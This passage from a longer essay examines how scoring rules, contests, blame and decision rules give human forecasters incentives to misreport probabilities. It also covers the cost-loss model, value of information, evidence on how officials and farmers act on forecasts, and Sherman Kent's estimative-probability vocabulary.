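Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing what to forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves this for an average Brier score. A forecaster who knows that an event's true probability is q, and reports it, expects a penalty of q(1 − q). If their average so far is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, they should expect any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% to make it worse, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% will make it worse whatever happens, because its penalty is always above 0.16. Yet decision-makers often want the most help with these uncertain questions.

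Adding up scores instead of averaging them can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a platform awards points to forecasters whose penalty is lower than the average of the others' penalties. The crowd's average forecast earns points whenever its members disagree, so anyone can collect points by copying it on every question. One of the two authors, who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought this could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months. Copying also makes the crowd slower to react to news, since the copied forecasts often stay in the average after they are out of date.

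The timing of settlement can distort a score much more than this. Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, averaged each forecaster's daily penalties over the days a question had been open. Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year, but the event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and otherwise will not happen at all. If it happens, the question closes early and the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, the same forecast counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards expects a penalty of

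0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when p is about 74%. Someone who believes 10% should therefore say 74%.

The company told Sempere and Lawsen that it had noticed this flaw during the IARPA tournament and pointed it out to IARPA, but that other participants had voted not to correct it. The flaw may have made extremising look better than it is, though Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small. They show that honesty becomes optimal again if each day counts as a share of the question's full planned length, even if the question closes early. Metaculus already scored questions this way, which confused new users, who wondered why they earned so few points on questions that closed early.

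Even a correct scoring formula cannot help if forecasters do not expect to be around when the question settles. One leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a site about security and technology, commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company within four years. He said a "yes" could earn him points soon, while a "no" would come so late that he probably wouldn't care by then. Questions about whether an AI disaster will happen by some distant date can also settle as "yes" early, but as "no" only at the deadline.

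The person who decides whether a forecast came true can also judge generously. Suppose a staff member gave a grantee an 80% chance of reaching a milestone, and the grantee reached most of it. Counting that as a success gives a penalty of 0.04, while counting it as a failure gives 0.64. Over twenty forecasts, this one judgement changes the average penalty by 0.03. The staff member may be sincere, since people who expected a success may see one.

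If someone settles many doubtful cases in favour of the outcome they thought more likely, the events they called likely will appear to happen more often than they said, and the events they called unlikely less often. They will look underconfident, or less overconfident than they are. Direct measurements of this bias are scarce because they require a second person to settle the same questions. An organisation whose staff settle their own predictions, as Open Philanthropy's do, could ask a colleague to settle a random sample again without seeing the probabilities. This would take little work and would show how large the bias is.

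Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are, even if nobody games the scoring. Schwarz says that questions about the future of AI are among the hardest, and that the best forecasters do not do much better than chance on them but come far closer to certainty on macroeconomics. A manager who ranked staff by their raw Brier scores would tend to favour those who avoided questions about AI.

Weather researchers adjust for this by comparing the score with outcome variance. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined three sources of rain forecasts in the United States. One of them, CustomWeather, gave the chance of rain over 24 hours, while the other two covered only 12. It rained in about 31% of the longer periods in the cooler months and 22% of the shorter ones, so outcome variance was about 0.21 for CustomWeather and 0.17 for the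 others. With equal skill, CustomWeather would have had a worse Brier score. The researchers therefore used

skill score = 1 − Brier score / outcome variance

which is the share of the uncertainty that the forecasts removed.

They had nearly 13 million forecasts of one kind of event. An organisation with a few dozen varied questions would do better to have everyone forecast all of them, which also stops people from picking the easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a milder version, in which anyone who skips a question is given the crowd's forecast for it. The Good Judgment Project did something similar, but its forecasters could still gain by skipping questions.

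### Prizes for the best forecaster

Suppose ten colleagues forecast a single event, and the one with the best score wins a prize. All ten believe the chance is 70%, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 70%, everyone ties, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of the prize. If the tenth says 99%, they win outright whenever the event happens, which they believe is 70% likely. Exaggerating raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.29 but makes them seven times as likely to win. Even saying 1% would give them a 30% chance of winning, compared with 10% for reporting their true belief.

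*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their own score and doing better than a rival. It finds that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. A manager who takes those probabilities at face value may think the forecasters are overconfident even when their private beliefs are well calibrated.

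*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Publicity can work like a prize. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who have the same information but earn more for their employers if they are the ones who turn out to be right. When only publicity matters, their forecasts spread out to match the probabilities. If they all think there is a 20% chance of 3% growth, a fifth of them will predict 3%. Someone reading the forecasts would wrongly conclude that the economists disagree widely.

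The researchers then studied 20 years of growth forecasts in *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that holds an annual dinner in honour of its most accurate forecaster. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many economists regularly made predictions far from it. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, differed most from the average, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. This fits the model, although the independents may also have used different methods or enjoyed disagreeing.

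Contests also discourage people from sharing information. Metaculus once offered $50,000 in prizes for forecasting AI progress, and the organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant in the later rounds. One of the site's ten best forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less, especially in contests with money at stake, after realising that it was better not to share. Scoring a group on its joint forecast would remove the motive to withhold information. The Good Judgment Project's teams offer some support for this idea, though their advantage is disputed.

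Even when everyone is honest, a prize can also go to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest in which 300 people answered 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. People who know the true probabilities almost exactly give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same scores. Among the many who are slightly less accurate, a few happen to err toward the actual outcome on most questions and beat them.

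The result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, which is unrealistic for people who read the same news. Selecting a sizeable top group, as the Good Judgment Project did, still seems to find real skill, even if the single winner may be lucky.

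Forecasters have less reason to exaggerate in longer contests. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others on five questions about quantities. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time when misstating the uncertainty on two questions. After about ten questions, distorting the forecast on any one of them gained much less.

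Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give people a strict reason to be honest if it picks its winner without any randomness. They propose a lottery instead. With n forecasters of one event, each has a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (average penalty of the others − own penalty)

In the example with ten colleagues, honest forecasters each have a 10% chance of winning. The one who says 99% expects a penalty 0.084 higher than the others, which lowers that person's chance to about 9.2%. Exaggerating no longer helps, but skill improves the odds only a little, since nobody's chance can exceed 20%.

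When there are many questions, the organisers can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster is almost certain to win if there are enough questions, but the number needed may be very large. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the original guarantee needed about a million settled questions to pick a nearly optimal forecaster out of 100, and proves that the lottery needs far fewer. The paper also gives a different method, for which the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, if the organisers can tolerate forecasters slightly misstating their beliefs.

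The evidence for these remedies consists of proofs. Most organisations could avoid the problem more simply by paying people according to their scores, with no prize for rank. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) shows how to do this on a fixed budget, by paying each forecaster according to the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's.

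Exaggeration does not always harm the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts, presumably because exaggeration extremises the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Formulas that already extremise can work well with honest forecasts.

### Forecasts as bids and targets

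People may care much less about their score than about what a forecast can get them. If writing 90% instead of 70% wins approval for a grant that a programme officer cares about, the 0.04 they expect to lose on their score may seem small.

After approval, the officer may instead be tempted to forecast too low, if managers treat the forecast as a target and judge the officer by whether the grantee meets it. The economist Michael Jensen made this argument about company budgets in *Paying People to Lie* (2003). Managers who earn a bonus for meeting their budget have a reason to propose one they can easily beat. Jensen wanted companies to pay managers for what they achieve, on a scale that does not depend on the budget, so that they lose no pay by saying what they expect.

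The closest evidence about probabilities and forecasts comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Laster and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Ito, which found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether the forecasters were hopeful or were responding to pressure at work. Traders in Google's internal prediction market were similarly optimistic about the company. None of these people were bidding for a budget, so the findings show that interests can influence forecasts, but not how much a typical grant proposal is padded.

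An organisation could ask somebody with no stake in the grant for a second forecast and compare the two over time. If the officers' forecasts were consistently higher and less accurate, managers could correct for it. But people with a stake in a project often know the most about it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), by Boutilier, looks for scoring rules that work for such people. One approach is to pay them enough to cancel out their stake in the decision, but the organisation then has to know how large that stake is.

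### Unequal blame

People may also skew their forecasts if they expect more blame for one kind of mistake than for another. The usual example is the "wet bias" of rain forecasts. People complain more about getting soaked after hearing that rain was unlikely than about carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so a forecaster might overstate the chance of rain. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 of the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. When it gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

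A small change to the Brier score shows how much blame would explain that gap. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q, and cares k times as much about the penalty when it rains as about the penalty when it stays dry. Their best forecast is

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

Shading a forecast to avoid blame can distort small probabilities badly. A forecaster who believes that a disaster has a 1% chance, and who expects ten times as much blame for missing it as for a false alarm, would say about 9%. If the forecaster believes the chance is 5.5%, a blame ratio of about 4.3 gives a forecast of 20%. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* makes a similar point about economists, whose apparently irrational errors may be a sensible response to being penalized more for errors in one direction than in the other.

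But blame may not have caused the wet bias. Bickel and Kim found that human forecasters introduced it when they adjusted the computer's guidance, and they suggest that the editing software could be responsible. Forecasters edited a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm then changed the probability to match. Despite this bias at low probabilities, the forecasts that people adjusted were much better calibrated than the longer-range ones they left alone.

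Blame can also push forecasts towards 50%. If managers punish a confident mistake more than a timid one, staff will avoid extreme probabilities such as 5% or 95%. This is one possible explanation for the underconfidence that Mandel and Barnes found among intelligence analysts.

The natural remedy is to keep the forecast separate from the precaution. A forecaster can report a 5% chance of rain, and people who dislike getting wet can decide to take precautions even at that low probability. Publishing calibration figures also lets users correct the forecasts themselves.

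The Weather Channel's later record gives mixed evidence of improvement. Its next-day forecasts were 3.4 percentage points too high on average from 2004 to 2006. In a larger dataset from 2008 to 2010, Bickel and colleagues found them 3.2 points too high in the cooler half of the year but only 0.6 points too high in the warmer half. *TWC West*, a summary of the same data, reports that rain followed 20% forecasts 16% of the time in California and Nevada. That figure includes forecasts made up to nine days ahead, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 5.5%. The studies also covered different places, and neither shows whether feedback about the bias helped reduce it.

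### Forecasts about the options not taken

A funder that uses forecasts to choose between options sees the result of only the one it chose. Open Philanthropy adds a forecast to its database after approving the grant, so it never learns how the rejected grants would have turned out. In theory, this could give an adviser a reason to lie.

Suppose a funder will back whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and will score its adviser on that project alone. The adviser believes project A has a 60% chance and project B a 10% chance. If the adviser says so, the funder backs A, and the adviser expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead says 5% for A and 10% for B, the funder backs B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Because the false forecast about A goes unscored, the adviser can expect a better score by steering the funder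 towards a project that is one-sixth as likely to succeed.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats the options alike can give an adviser a strict reason to be honest if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best (summarised in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, 2026). Chen and Kash showed in 2011 that a strict guarantee of honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out their model, in which the decision-maker announces in advance how the forecasts will determine those chances.

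In the example, the funder could promise to back the favourite with probability 0.9 and the other project with probability 0.1. It would then divide the adviser's penalty by the probability of the choice it made. If A is the favourite, the adviser's expected penalty is

0.9 × (penalty on A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (penalty on B / 0.1) = penalty on A + penalty on B

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total as if the funder had tried both projects and scored both forecasts. An honest adviser expects 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Saying 5% for A now adds (0.6 − 0.05)² = 0.30 to that total, whichever project becomes the favourite. If one project had no chance of being tried, its forecast would affect the adviser only by changing the decision, and the adviser would again have a reason to mislead. The same method works for markets, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders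 do not need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

The drawback is that the funder must sometimes back a project it expects to do worse. It can do this rarely, but then the scores become erratic, because a forecast with a 1% chance of being tested has its penalty multiplied by a hundred if it is tested. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this exposes whoever pays the forecasters to large losses.

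Drawing lots between small grants near the cut-off might be acceptable, and it would also let the funder measure how good its rejections are. But a company or government would be very unlikely to draw lots over whether to release an AI system that it thought might be dangerous.

Each way of avoiding the lottery has a drawback. The funder can ask for forecasts of a proxy that it will observe whichever proposal it funds, such as an independent panel's later rating of both proposals. It can then pick the option with the best forecast, but it has to trust that the proxy tracks what it cares about. *Beyond Self-Resolution* also lists a 2024 proposal by Hudson to score several advisers jointly, so that one adviser's gain is another's loss.

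These proposals are mathematical and assume an adviser who cares only about the score. Most advisers also want the better project to succeed, and documented cases of someone undermining a good option to protect a forecasting record are hard to find. The problem is probably minor for a funder that gives its staff's scores little weight. If a funder ties pay or promotion to the scores, it could score advice by how much the recommended action turned out to be worth. The adviser would then have a reason to recommend the better project, but the funder would need many such decisions to tell good advice from luck.

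## When a more accurate forecast leads to a better decision

Even if an organisation's staff write useful questions and answer them honestly, better forecasts help only if they improve some of its decisions. A simple model from decision theory shows when a better forecast should improve a decision. Experiments on officials and farmers show how people respond to forecasts in practice.

### The cost–loss model

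Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. Anyone who takes it pays C for certain, while anyone who goes without it expects to lose pL, where p is the probability of the event. The precaution is worth taking when

p > C/L = c

The fraction c is the action threshold, so a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking at any probability above 10%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) take this model from Ångström's 1922 work and use it to judge forecasts by the costs of acting on them.

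The measure is regret, the extra cost compared with what someone who knew the outcome would have paid. If the loss is 1 and the precaution costs a fraction c of it, someone who takes the precaution unnecessarily has a regret of c. Someone who skips it and suffers the loss pays 1 instead of c, so the regret is 1 − c.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person who trusts a forecast of p takes every precaution with c below p. Averaged over all values of c, the regret is

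- if the event does not happen: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2
- if the event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

Each is half the Brier penalty. The Brier score therefore measures what forecasts are worth to someone whose action threshold could be anything. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of one half, which does not affect how forecasters rank.)

Training improved the accuracy of people working alone in the IARPA tournament by about 0.015. If thresholds are evenly spread, an improvement of that size would save roughly 0.75% of the loss at stake in each decision, or $7,500 if the loss is $1 million.

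The saving also depends on the user choosing the right threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) compares users who match their threshold to the cost of acting with users who ignore it. Picking a threshold at random raises the average regret from half the squared gap between forecast and outcome to half the gap itself. For a 70% forecast of an event that happens, regret rises from 0.045 to 0.15. An official who acts only on events that seem "likely", whatever the precaution costs, wastes good forecasts in a similar way.

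### A $10 million safeguard

Few organisations face decisions whose probability thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A $10 million safeguard that would fully prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying when the probability of that loss is above a threshold of 1%. Better evidence that lowers the forecast from 20% to 5% doesn't change the decision, but if it lowers the forecast from 2% to 0.5%, the safeguard is no longer worth its price.

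The Brier score rewards these improvements in the opposite order. If the event does not happen, moving from 20% to 5% lowers the penalty by 0.04 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. Moving from 2% to 0.5% lowers it by 0.0004 − 0.000025 = 0.000375, a hundredth as much.

The smaller revision can make a difference of millions of dollars. If the true probability is 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 million, and a funder that still believes 2% wastes $5 million on average by buying the safeguard. If the true probability is 2% and the funder wrongly believes 0.5%, it saves $10 million by not buying the safeguard but faces an expected loss of $20 million. A wrong forecast does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the true probability. If they are on opposite sides, the expected waste is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the loss (Sharma, 2026, *Budgeted Proper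 Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*).

An employee of the donor adviser Founders Pledge, commenting on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%. In the cost–loss model, the difference matters only if the precaution costs between 63% and 65% of the loss, which is unusual. The difference between 0.5% and 2% is smaller in percentage points, but it could matter more often, because many precautions against catastrophe could cost between 0.5% and 2% of the loss.

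### Scores for a particular threshold

An organisation that knows roughly where its thresholds lie can use a score that concentrates on them. Medical statisticians had complained that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would consider, so Flores and colleagues developed a version that averages regret over only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy.

For the $10 million safeguard, the range might be 0 to 2%. The table shows how much each revision improves the two scores if the event does not happen.

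| Revision to the forecast | Effect on the decision | Fall in Brier penalty | Fall in average regret for thresholds from 0 to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 5% | None | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 2% to 0.5% | Funder drops the safeguard | 0.000375 | 0.0094 |

If the event does happen, the restricted score gives the 0.5% forecast an average regret of 0.74, and gives the other three forecasts none.

Under the restricted score, forecasters who believe the probability is 20% lose nothing by saying 5%, so they have no reason to work out which is right. That becomes a problem if somebody later wants to use the same forecast for a different decision. Sharma proposes giving every threshold some minimum weight and putting the rest where decisions are likely to fall, so that forecasters still expect a worse score if they report anything other than what they believe.

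However, tailoring the score does not guarantee better decisions. Sharma used several scores to train simple statistical models on simulated data, then measured the regret from acting on their forecasts. The ordinary logarithmic score did best when the model could represent the true pattern in the data. Otherwise, the Brier score and the tailored scores performed almost equally well, and all did better than the logarithmic score. The simulations concerned training models rather than judging people, but they are a reason not to expect much from the choice of score alone.

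The threshold may also be harder to estimate than the probability. Suppose the same $10 million safeguard would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss. Its benefit would be $100 million times the probability of the event, so its threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. Lowering the forecast from 20% to 5% would now reverse the decision, but lowering it from 2% to 0.5% no longer would. A funder that doesn't know how well its safeguard works may learn more by studying the safeguard than by refining its forecast of the disaster.

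### The value of information

Decision analysts measure what a better forecast is worth by its value of information, which is the expected result of choosing with the information minus the expected result of choosing without it. They have to calculate this before they know what the information will be, so the calculation covers every forecast that might result.

Suppose the funder currently believes 2% and would buy the safeguard for $10 million. It could first commission a study that has an 80% chance of lowering the forecast to 0.5% and a 20% chance of raising it to 8%. These average 2%, as they must if the current forecast already reflects what the funder knows. After a low result, the funder would skip the safeguard and expect to lose $5 million. After a high result, it would spend the $10 million. The expected cost with the study is

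0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $6 million

so the study is worth up to $4 million. Perfect foresight would be worth $9.8 million, because the funder would then pay for the safeguard only in the 2% of cases where it was needed.

The table compares this study with two others. The expected improvement in the Brier score equals the variance of the possible revised forecasts if those forecasts are well calibrated.

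| Current forecast | Possible forecasts after the study | Expected improvement in Brier score | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% or 35%, equally likely | 0.0225 | $0 |
| 2% | 0.5% (80% chance) or 8% (20% chance) | 0.0009 | $4 million |
| 2% | 1.5% (80% chance) or 4% (20% chance) | 0.0001 | $0 |

The study that improves accuracy most is worth nothing for this decision, because the funder would buy the safeguard whatever the result. The study might be valuable for another decision, such as whether to spend $100 million on a stronger safeguard.

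In theory, free information cannot make a single decision-maker worse off on average, because they can ignore it. But studies cost money and delay action, and people can misread the results.

Forecasts of an action's effects are often more directly useful than forecasts of events. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the results. The latest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Vivalt suggests concentrating new research where the models are uncertain and an answer could change a policy.

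Her results also show that a forecast does not determine a choice by itself. Two funders with the same forecasts might rank programmes differently, one by expected effect and the other, looking for rare large successes, by the optimistic end of each forecast. If both picked the top tenth, between 21% and 40% of their selections would differ, depending on the model.

Some forecasting researchers now want to start with the decision. Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports on a panel where Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with what policymakers care about. His criticism is similar to the sceptical essay's complaint about forecasting, but he draws a more hopeful conclusion.

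### How officials respond to probabilities

In the cost–loss model, people take a probability at face value and compare it with a threshold. National security officials often have no probability to compare. When General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he said this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not say how good that prospect was, or whether the improvement would justify sending them.

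*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. Participants given numerical probabilities were less willing to support proposed risky actions and more open to gathering information first. Many officials defend vague language on the grounds that numbers make guesswork look scientific, but if numbers created false confidence, they should have had the opposite effect.

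This is encouraging, but caution is not always the better choice. A risky action can be worth taking at a 30% chance of success if the gain is large enough, and more information is worth having only if it might change the decision. To show that numbers improved the choices, an experiment would need scenarios with known gains and losses, so that researchers could tell which choice was right. The participants were also answering a survey, with no soldiers or money at risk.

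Participants who had to estimate probabilities as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. An organisation might therefore give its decision-makers numbers but be more selective about who produces them. Training may also help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

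A forecast also has to change what the decision-maker believes. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, including 162 of the 526 eligible people at the main workshops. Participants first estimated the effect of a development programme and how likely other effect sizes were. They then saw research results and revised their answers. The researchers varied the size of the reported effect and its margin of error.

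They compared the revisions with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs. For beliefs and results that follow a bell curve, it says to move from the old estimate towards the new result by the fraction

variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the result)

If a belief and a study are equally uncertain, someone who expects a programme to raise school attendance by 10 points and then reads a study that found 5 should move halfway, to 7.5. If the study's variance is four times the belief's, they should move only a fifth of the way, to 9.

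Participants departed from the rule by changing their expectations more after good news than after equally surprising bad news, and by paying too little attention to the margin of error. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies. They would also be too certain, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than it should be.

Exaggerating a programme's effect by 10% changes the decision only when the programme is close to the threshold for approval. If a programme must raise attendance by 10 points to justify its cost, someone who should estimate 9.5 points might estimate about 10.4 and approve it, but they would still reject a programme that should be estimated at 6. Overconfidence can affect more decisions, because people who are too certain underestimate the chance that further evidence would change their minds.

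The policymakers, aid staff and researchers showed similar biases but differed more in what they believed at the start. Policymakers expected larger effects and felt more certain of them, despite knowing the programmes less well. Better presentation reduced the biases somewhat. People gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval.

Policymakers also consider more than probabilities and effect sizes. In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked policymakers to weigh evidence that varied in several respects at once. Their recommendations depended strongly on the size of a programme's effect, its feasibility and how well it suited local conditions. A forecast that a policy would work may therefore have little effect on officials' decision if they think they cannot carry the policy out.

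### Budgets for large projects

Infrastructure offers a test outside the laboratory because some governments have required planners to use reference-class forecasting. In this method, planners collect similar past projects, measure how far those projects' costs exceeded the original estimates, and adjust the new project's estimate accordingly. The United Kingdom made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reviews the percentages that planners add to their estimates under this system.

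A smaller overrun does not show that anyone made a better decision. Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost £1 billion and bring benefits worth £1.3 billion. Similar railways have cost 40% more than planned, so the adjusted estimate is £1.4 billion. If ministers cancel or redesign the project as a result, the forecast has changed a decision. If they approve it with a £1.4 billion budget and it costs exactly that, there is no overrun, but the public has still paid more than the railway is worth. The larger budget might also weaken the pressure to control costs.

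To find out whether the method improves choices, researchers would need to know which projects ministers rejected or changed because of the adjusted figures. They cannot tell by comparing overruns before and after 2003, even if overruns fell. Park also points out that the method was designed to correct honest mistakes. Promoters who understate costs to win approval may respond by choosing past projects with small overruns for the comparison, or by exaggerating the benefits instead.

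In 2009 the Danish parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner to replace the country's railway signals. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* reports that the project failed to meet its objectives even though planners had used reference-class forecasting. The study attributes this to the many parties with their own interests who shape an estimate. The case is a reason not to rely on the method alone, but a single failure cannot show that the forecast was bad or that parliament should have refused the money.

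### The missing trials

The clearest evidence that a forecast can improve real decisions comes from a trial with farmers in India. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, an offer of insurance, or neither. The forecast changed what farmers believed about the coming season, and they adjusted how much land they planted, which crops they grew and how much they spent. Their overall welfare improved. Farmers who received worse news than they had expected planted substantially less land and cut some of their spending.

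The trial tracked how the forecast affected farmers' beliefs, actions and results. But the farmers had unusually good conditions for using a forecast. The forecast was about the event their choices depended on, it arrived while they could still change their plans, and they gained or lost from their own decisions. Staff in a large institution may have to persuade a committee before they can act, and someone else usually suffers the consequences of a mistake.

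No comparable trial seems to exist for institutions. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote in 2026 that she knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's effect on decisions and was preparing one. She runs a platform that collects forecasts of social science results and thinks forecasts can be very useful, but she expects the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with them. No such trial had appeared by early December 2026. Her November paper on AI forecasts measured their accuracy, not how anyone used them. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (2026) reports a related trial covering 3,500 elected officials, but it concerns their demand for evidence in general.

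Because there are no trials, the argument relies heavily on testimony. The sceptical essay finds little sign that forecasting has led to demonstrably better decisions, after nearly $100 million of charitable funding. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions, but that most details were confidential. Outsiders cannot check such accounts, and even a decision-maker who sincerely credits a forecast might have made the same choice without it.

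While investigating a grant to a security think tank, the Founders Pledge employee found that almost everyone consulted saw accurate forecasts as something like a side effect. They cared more about writing good questions, breaking problems into parts and finding out where colleagues disagreed. If they are right, forecasting could improve decisions without improving accuracy, and a trial should be able to separate the effect of this work from the effect of more accurate forecasts.

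### What a sound trial would measure

To test whether more accurate forecasts improve decisions, a trial should give every team a probability for each decision. One group could get a simple base rate and the other the best available forecast, with the same layout and wording. A simpler trial that gave forecasts to only some teams would show whether forecasts help, but not whether accuracy does, because any benefit could come from having numbers to discuss.

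Research on computer advice suggests what else to measure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice. A programme officer might ignore the first few forecasts, then learn when to trust them, or might come to follow them without thinking. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects:

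- The immediate effect compares people receiving advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have always had advice with people receiving it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it, and so shows whether using it has strengthened or weakened their own judgement.
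- The global effect compares people who always have advice with people who never do, and equals the immediate and habituation effects added together.

To estimate all four, they recommend giving some people advice throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop receiving it at staggered dates. Randomising each decision separately would give misleading results, since an officer who has learned from forecasts on some grants may judge the remaining grants differently.

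They also stress that advice is often meant to benefit someone other than the person who receives it. A medical trial should measure patients' health as well as doctors' choices. A funder would likewise need to measure what its grants achieved and, ideally, what happened to the applicants it turned down.

Such a trial could need a very large number of decisions. Suppose better forecasts change one decision in ten, and each changed decision raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 60%. The overall success rate then rises only from 50% to 51%. A trial would need roughly 40,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

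The task would be easier if each team recorded a provisional choice before seeing the forecast and a revised choice afterwards. When the two differed, the organisers could draw lots to decide which one to carry out. Comparing success rates of 50% and 60% would then take about 400 changed decisions in each group, or some 8,000 decisions in all, which is still more than most funders could support.

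An organisation could ask its staff to record, before they see a forecast, what they plan to do and what probability would change their minds. After a year it could count how often a forecast crossed the stated threshold and how often the plan then changed. If forecasts regularly crossed the thresholds but plans stayed the same, the organisation would have a problem that more accurate forecasts could not fix. If forecasts almost never crossed them, it could stop forecasting those questions and look for decisions that a forecast was more likely to change.

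## Intelligence agencies that measured their forecasts

An official can compare a forecast with an action threshold only if the forecast has a definite meaning, and forecasts in intelligence reports have often been vague. The Joint Chiefs said the Bay of Pigs plan had a "fair chance of success." The phrase misled President Kennedy, and nobody could score the forecast afterwards because it was compatible with both success and failure.

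### Kent's numbers

Sherman Kent, a CIA officer, had met the same problem ten years earlier. In 1951 he helped write an estimate that warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-bloc neighbours. When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

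Kent told this story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, which proposed fixed meanings for common phrases about probability. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. Many analysts disliked the idea. Kent called them poets, as opposed to mathematicians like himself, and their view mostly prevailed.

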